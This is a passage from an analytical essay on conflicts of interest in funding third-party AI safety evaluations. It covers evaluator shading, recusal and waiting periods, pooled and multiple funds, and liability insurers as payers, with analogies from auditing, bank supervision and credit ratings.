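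Donors may own shares in AI companies even if evaluators don't. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that METR ultimately depends on money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. Protos had not checked the claim. Moskovitz has said he gains nothing personally from the shares, and the head of Coefficient Giving, one of the funders Bass named, wrote that the shares did not go to his organisation. METR's list of supporters includes neither Moskovitz's foundation nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete.

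The general worry is reasonable even if this claim is wrong. A foundation that holds a developer's shares has more to give away when the developer does well. A compulsory levy could replace such donors, but a voluntary pool that accepts gifts from philanthropists might pass their money on to evaluators.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit set up by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, accepts gifts that METR would refuse. It has received donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). Brundage said these donors "would love to see more accountability". That is plausible, but employees often also own shares in their companies. AVERI is a think tank and doesn't plan to sell audits, so any influence would affect its proposals for how auditing should work. By January 2026 it had raised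 $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to fund 14 staff for two years. Its backers included the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI systems and has a commercial interest in more auditing.

Accenture has a much larger stake in the company it will assess. In December 2025, nine months before their evaluation deal, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. About 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, and both companies would invest in a centre for designing new Claude-based services. Even if a pooled fund paid for the evaluation, Accenture would still earn money from Claude, and a damaging report could reduce its sales. Accenture could separate its evaluators from its sales staff, but the same executives would oversee both businesses.

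Accounting has a long history of this conflict. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients. The evidence that such work had corrupted audits was mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of inflated profits at companies that bought more consulting from their auditors. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors with more consulting income were no less likely to warn that a client might fail.

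### What remains of L

The earlier model split L, the benefit an evaluator protects by shading, into fees and access. It now needs two more parts:

L = F + A + J + B

L is the sum of F (fees and repeat contracts), A (access), J (the hope of a job) and B (other business with the developer). Shading is still L/k, so a pooled fund that reduces F to zero leaves shading of (A + J + B)/k. Shading reaches zero only if the evaluator and its staff want nothing else from the developer.

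The figures below are invented. They set k at 10 and assume that the fund's manager has no preference about the findings.

| Evaluator | F | A | J | B | Shading before the fund | Shading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit that charges nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Small firm living on fees | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Similar firm whose staff hope for jobs | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
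| Large firm that also sells the developer's product | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

With these numbers, the large firm shades as much under the fund as the small one did when it relied on fees. The fund doesn't reduce the non-profit's shading, because the non-profit had no fees to lose. A law that guaranteed access would help all four by reducing A. The table probably overstates J, because a report has several authors and not all of them want to work for the developer. It leaves out friendship because the model covers only deliberate shading, and much of friendship's influence is unconscious.

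### Disclosure, recusal and waiting periods

Other professions manage such ties without changing who pays, by making people disclose them, step aside from the case (recusal), or wait before taking a job with a company they assessed. Evaluators have begun to adopt similar rules. METR promises to disclose any conflicts it can't resolve. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out conflict rules and argues that evaluators deserve fair pay.

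Disclosing a conflict of interest is easy, but it can make advice more biased. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked volunteers to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer guessed too high. When the volunteers were told about this, the advisers exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt the warning excused them. The volunteers discounted the advice, but by too little. Experienced readers of AI evaluations may do better, especially if they can compare reports by several evaluators.

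Recusal keeps people with ties to a developer out of its assessment, but few people are qualified to do this work. Suppose 50 people are qualified to assess frontier models, and each of five developers has close ties to 30% of them. If the fund bars people only from assessing developers they have ties to, 35 remain available for each developer. If it excludes anyone with a tie to any of the five, only about 8 remain, assuming the ties are unrelated. The ties probably overlap, which would leave a few more, but that is still a small pool when METR's team at Anthropic alone has six people. The narrower rule seems much more workable, although it would let a developer's former employees assess its rivals.

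Fund managers can also have personal ties to the people they fund. *Request for Feedback*, a draft conflict policy for the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable grant-maker, would make members step aside if they are in a romantic relationship with an applicant or were in one within the past year. But it would require full recusal for relatively few conflicts, and would commit the fund to openness partly to compensate.

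Waiting periods are meant to limit the bias of evaluators who hope to work for a company they evaluate. American law bars an audit firm from auditing a company for a year if the company's chief executive or finance chief recently worked on its audit at that firm. Rating agencies instead must review the past year's ratings when an analyst leaves for a company they rated. A review is probably easier for AI evaluators to adopt because it doesn't stop anyone from changing jobs. A ban could discourage researchers from joining an evaluator, and METR already struggles to hire enough of them.

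A pooled fund could pay departing evaluators to wait before joining developers they had assessed. If ten evaluators left in a year and each received $400,000, this would cost $4 million, about 8% of the low estimate for Koivula and Tlaie's fund.

### Shared assumptions in a small field

These rules do little about beliefs that evaluators and developers share. METR developed an early version of the idea that developers should strengthen safeguards as measured abilities grow. Many developers have since adopted policies based on it, and METR now assesses some of those developers. Accountants call this a self-review threat, because people find it hard to see faults in their own designs. However, METR has shown some willingness to question the idea. In its review of Anthropic's report, it argued that AI could speed up research dangerously before reaching full automation, the threshold Anthropic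 had relied on.

The money also comes from a small circle. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, has supported both METR and AVERI. Coefficient Giving funds AVERI and Epoch AI. Fathom, which designed the framework for licensed evaluators, also funds AVERI. None of this is improper, but a new evaluator that doubted the field's main assumptions might struggle to find backers. A pooled fund could help by supporting such evaluators, unless its manager chose advisers from the same circle.

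Shared assumptions also weaken rechecks. If evaluators' errors are unrelated, averaging five reports cuts the typical error to 45% of a single report's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), five reports cut it only to 77%, and no number of reports can bring it below 71%. If two evaluators overlook the same risk, their agreement will look like confirmation.

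A fund could recruit from fields such as cybersecurity, medicine and accounting, where fewer people have worked at AI companies. These recruits would need time to learn how frontier models behave, and some would bring commercial ties. Accenture, for example, is a partial outsider to AI safety research, but it does more business with Anthropic than any of the company's other current evaluators.

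## Whether the moved bias is smaller, larger or different

A fund can recruit outsiders and pay people to wait before changing jobs, but its manager will still have preferences. Whether the public is better off than when developers paid depends partly on the size and direction of the remaining bias, whether readers can predict and correct for it, and whether it affects all developers equally.

### Two equally risky models

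An example with invented numbers shows how these four points interact in the shading formula. Two developers each have an AI model with a true risk of 6, and a regulator blocks any model that scores above 5, so both models should fail. An evaluator reports a score of 6 − L/k, where L/k is its shading and L now also includes any pull from the fund manager.

When each developer pays its own evaluator, L is 4 and k is 2. The evaluators shade their scores by 2 and report 4, so both models pass. Under a neutral fund, the evaluators depend on the developers only for access, so L falls to 1. They now report 5.5, and both models fail.

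Suppose instead that a partisan manager inherits the 3 units of pull that the developers lost, and uses two thirds of it to help one company and hurt the other. L is then 3 for the favoured company and −1 for its rival. The evaluators report 4.5 for the favoured company's model, which passes, and 6.5 for the rival's equally risky model, which fails.

| Arrangement | L for each developer | Scores when k is 2 | Scores when rechecks double k to 4 |
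|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-pays | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4, both pass | 5 and 5, both pass |
| Neutral fund | 1 and 1 | 5.5 and 5.5, both fail | 5.75 and 5.75, both fail |
| Partisan fund | 3 and −1 | 4.5 and 6.5, one passes | 5.25 and 6.25, both fail |

Doubling k halves shading, whoever causes it and in whichever direction. Under the partisan fund, rechecks are enough to make both models fail. If developers pay, rechecks alone raise the scores only to 5, and both models still narrowly pass. Slightly stronger rechecks would make them fail, so the example doesn't prove that a fund is necessary. The example also assumes that the partisan manager can't weaken the rechecks.

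The fund's error would be larger than the old one only if the manager's own pull exceeded 3 units towards leniency or 5 towards harshness. As in the earlier example, this is mainly a danger when the manager is an evaluator's only customer.

Harsh errors also cause harm. A model from the disfavoured company with a true risk of 4.8 should pass, but the partisan fund's evaluator would report 5.3 and block it. An evaluator paid by the developer would almost never make that mistake.

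### What readers can correct

One advantage of developer-pays bias is that everyone knows its direction. A reader who knows that evaluators usually take 2 off the score can add it back and recover the true 6. The partisan fund's bias is smaller on average but harder to remove. A reader who knows only the average shading, 0.5, would correct the two scores to 5 and 7, and each would still be wrong by 1. A reader who also knew which company the manager favoured could correct for that, but managers rarely announce such preferences, and elections can reverse them.

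In practice, readers don't fully correct for developer-pays bias. Investors who bought loans with inflated ratings apparently didn't allow for the whole conflict of interest. A regulator could build the correction into its rule by lowering the maximum passing score from 5 to 3, but that would penalise honest scoring. An evaluator that honestly scored a safe enough model at 4 would fail it, while one that lowered its score by 2 would report 2 and pass it.

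Developer-pays also treats companies unequally. Suppose a large developer can offer an evaluator plenty of future work, so L is 4, while a start-up can offer little, so L is 1. With k at 2, the large company's model scores 4 and passes, while the start-up's scores 5.5 and fails. This is as unequal as the partisan fund, but it benefits companies with more money instead of those in political favour. If developers disclose their contracts, outsiders can at least estimate what each one spends on evaluation.

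### Two examiners for the same banks

Bank supervision offers some evidence of how much public assessors differ when they apply the same rules. After a 1994 US law, federal and state supervisors took turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed cycle of 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave the same bank. Because the rotation was fixed, banks in trouble could not choose the more lenient examiner.

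Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed this by upgrading more often. The gap was largest for the quality of a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgment. Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal supervision. Some tidied up their books before a federal examination, so the true gap in strictness may be larger than the measured one.

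The later record suggests that state supervisors were too lenient, rather than federal supervisors too harsh. Banks failed more often in states whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, and a wide gap between the two at a particular bank predicted later trouble there. Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors were softer mainly because they cared about the local economy, and partly because they had less money and fewer skilled staff. They found no sign that supervisors were trying to get jobs at banks.

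This evidence fits the idea that a fund's bias depends on what its manager cares about. A state that relies on AI companies for jobs might run a fund that leans towards leniency even if no company lobbies it. The bias might also vary over time, since state supervisors became more lenient relative to federal ones when the local economy was weak. A reader who had learned in good years how much to discount a manager's reports would then discount them too little in bad years.

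The fixed rotation also offers a way to measure such leanings with little extra work. If two managers took turns commissioning evaluations of the same developer, a persistent gap between their reports would show that at least one was leaning, but not which one. With only a handful of developers, the gap would take years to appear.

### The best payer in theory

In *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2016) model investors who use a credit rating to decide whether to finance a company, when nobody can see how hard the rating agency works. They work out the best way to pay the agency when the company, the investors, or a planner seeking the best result for society orders the rating. In the model, rating errors are larger when the company orders the rating than when investors do, and in both cases they are larger than is best for society.

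The result favours a pooled fund only to the extent that its manager behaves like the planner. The planner in the model has no budget to defend and no favourite company, so the theory doesn't show how a manager with either would compare. The model is also about agencies that put in too little effort, which differs from shading because it leads to mistakes in both directions, as with the Gujarat auditors who invented readings.

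Two further results matter for the design of a fund. Investors order ratings too readily compared with the company or the planner, which suggests that customers who paid for AI evaluations might commission more of them than the information is worth. The best pay scheme also makes the agency slow to admit mistakes. Evaluators whom an AI fund rewarded for accuracy might be similarly reluctant, because correcting a report means admitting it was wrong. The fund could counter this by paying evaluators to correct errors they find themselves.

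### Several funds instead of one

If one manager can be partisan, an obvious solution is to have several. The best-known argument for this comes from work on the press. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, modelled a politician who wants to hide bad news that several media outlets have discovered. The politician can offer each outlet money or favours to keep quiet, but the news gets out if even one outlet publishes it.

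Suppose an outlet earns 2 if it alone publishes the story, and staying in office is worth 9 to the politician. If all four outlets published, they would share the audience and earn 0.5 each, or 2 in total. Buying their silence costs more than that, because if three outlets have agreed to stay quiet, the fourth can have the story to itself and won't accept less than 2. The same holds for each of the others, so the politician has to pay 8. With five outlets the politician would have to pay 10, which is more than the office is worth, so the news comes out.

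In general, the politician can silence the press only if N × S × T is less than V. N is the number of outlets, S is the value to an outlet of being the only one with the story, and V is the value to the politician of staying in office. T is what it costs the politician to deliver one unit of benefit to an outlet, and it is high when laws and separate ownership make favours hard to pass on. If T rises from 1 to 2 in the example, the politician can afford to silence only two outlets.

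Besley and Prat found a pattern consistent with this across 88 countries. Where the state owned more than 30% of the newspaper market, the head of government had been in office for an average of 12.4 years, compared with 5.2 elsewhere. They warn that such comparisons don't establish cause, and leaders who are hard to remove may well take over newspapers.

Funds could play the same role as the outlets. If three funds each commissioned an evaluation of the same model, a developer or minister who wanted to hide a fault would have to influence all three. An evaluator that upset one fund's manager could look for work from the other two. But this argument depends on conditions that AI evaluation may not meet.

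One is that an outlet gains from publishing what the others suppress. Newspapers gain readers from a scoop, but a fund with a guaranteed budget may gain nothing. S would then be close to zero, and it would take little to keep the funds silent, however many there were. Managers who care about their reputations would have some reason to publish, and a legal duty would give them a stronger one.

Access is a harder problem. Besley and Prat also considered a politician who offers outlets exclusive interviews instead of money. More outlets still help, because an interview is worth less when many others get one. But access to an unreleased model loses little of its value to an evaluator when another evaluator also has it, because each needs it to do the work. A developer could therefore reward three friendly evaluators almost as easily as one. Several funds would need the same legal right of access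 that a single fund needs.

The number of funds also matters less than the number of organisations able to find the fault. In Besley and Prat's model, when outlets choose how much to invest in reporting, only the best outlets are worth silencing. Three funds that all hired the same evaluator would offer little more protection than one, and three agencies under the same minister might all follow the same instruction.

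The press model assumes that outlets can hide news but can't invent it. It therefore applies to leniency but not to harshness, because an evaluator can exaggerate a judgment about deception or safety culture without inventing facts. If a regulator blocked an AI model whenever any of three evaluators failed it, honest random errors alone would make the worst of the three scores too harsh on average, the reverse of rating shopping. Using the middle score would avoid that bias but let two lenient managers outvote a strict one.

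Bank supervision shows that sharing the work can also weaken it. Before the rotation began, federal and state supervisors oversaw banks in the same period, and Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became more lenient once the supervisors took turns. They also cite Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in American history. Congressional investigators blamed the failure largely on delayed action, which they traced to inconsistent oversight by two federal agencies. Two AI funds would probably do better to assess the same model at the same time, although this would cost more and take up more of the developer's staff time.

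Developers must not be able to choose between the funds. The American Banker opinion article *Regardless of who leads it, OCC has inherent conflict of interest* points out that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal banking agency, gets almost all its money from examination fees paid by the banks it oversees. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another federal banking agency, collects insurance premiums from all American banks, whoever their main supervisor is. If AI funds depended on fees from the developers that picked them, they would compete to be picked, and the developers would regain the power the funds were meant to take away. A common levy divided among the funds in fixed shares would prevent that.

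### Insurers as payers

A rival proposal would have evaluations paid for by a party that loses money when they are wrong. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a fellow of the Institute for Law and AI, argues in an essay for AI Frontiers that governments should require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer itself or hire an independent evaluator. It would lose money on claims if it set the premium too low, and lose the client if it set the premium too high.

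Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, the American product tester, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers pay for its tests today. He thinks this still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might injure, so they insist on safe products. A rogue AI model might attack a company that had never used it, so customers would have less reason to demand good tests.

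The developer would still choose its insurer, so it could shop for a lenient one, as borrowers shop for ratings. But unlike a rating agency, a lenient insurer pays claims when it misjudges a risk. In the shading model, these claims raise k, and could raise it a great deal for harms that happen fairly often.

Insurers have much less reason to be accurate about disasters. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its developer's policy pays out at most $5 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's share is only $50 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would save society $500 million a year and the insurer $25 million. If it cost $100 million a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

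Weil accepts this and says insurers would have no more at stake in such cases than a paid auditor. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of extreme risks. He also argues that largely the same precautions, such as better containment during tests, guard against both ordinary and extreme harms. That is plausible for containment but less plausible for precautions against a fault that does no harm until a model becomes much more capable.

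Insurers would also tend to favour whatever reduces claims, which isn't always what reduces harm. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how some cyber insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings could have become evidence of negligence. An insurer that hired AI evaluators would have a similar reason to keep a damaging report private. Trout recommends disclosure laws and clearer liability rules.

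Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in Lawfare that liability insurers are unlikely to set prices that encourage AI companies to be safer, drawing on the history of cyber insurance. Cyber insurers struggled to learn how often attacks happened and what they cost because companies hid attacks to protect their reputations, according to a blog post by the Institute for Law and AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents to address the same lack of data.

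Trout replies that insurers have priced rare disasters before. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report at the time estimated one per 20,000. The insurers' figure turned out to be about right. This is the best evidence that a financial stake improves judgment about rare events, but it is one case, and reactors change far more slowly than AI models. Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, though he finished the research before joining it. He and Weil also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with many others. That paper singles out insurers and regulators as payers that deserve attention, but its support is less independent than it might seem.

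Insurance could also treat developers unequally. Trout expects that if insurers excluded AI disasters from their policies, the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks. Smaller developers would pay very high premiums or go without cover. The companies with the most powerful models might then have no outside insurer unless the law required one.

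He would prefer a mutual, a non-profit insurer that the AI companies own together. It resembles a pool run by developers, but its members would have to pay for one another's accidents. Each would lose money if a rival's evaluator were too lenient, so each would have a reason to want strict tests of the others. They would still share an interest in defining narrowly what the mutual has to cover.

Trout's earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes the design closest to a pooled fund. A government agency would insure developers against disasters and charge them a compulsory fee for each large training run, and independent experts would model the risks and conduct safety research. Trout recommends basing the fee on the effective computing power used in training. A developer could not lower this fee by getting a more favorable report. If the agency based the fee on evaluation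 results instead, developers would have a new reason to press evaluators for leniency, even though they no longer chose or paid them.
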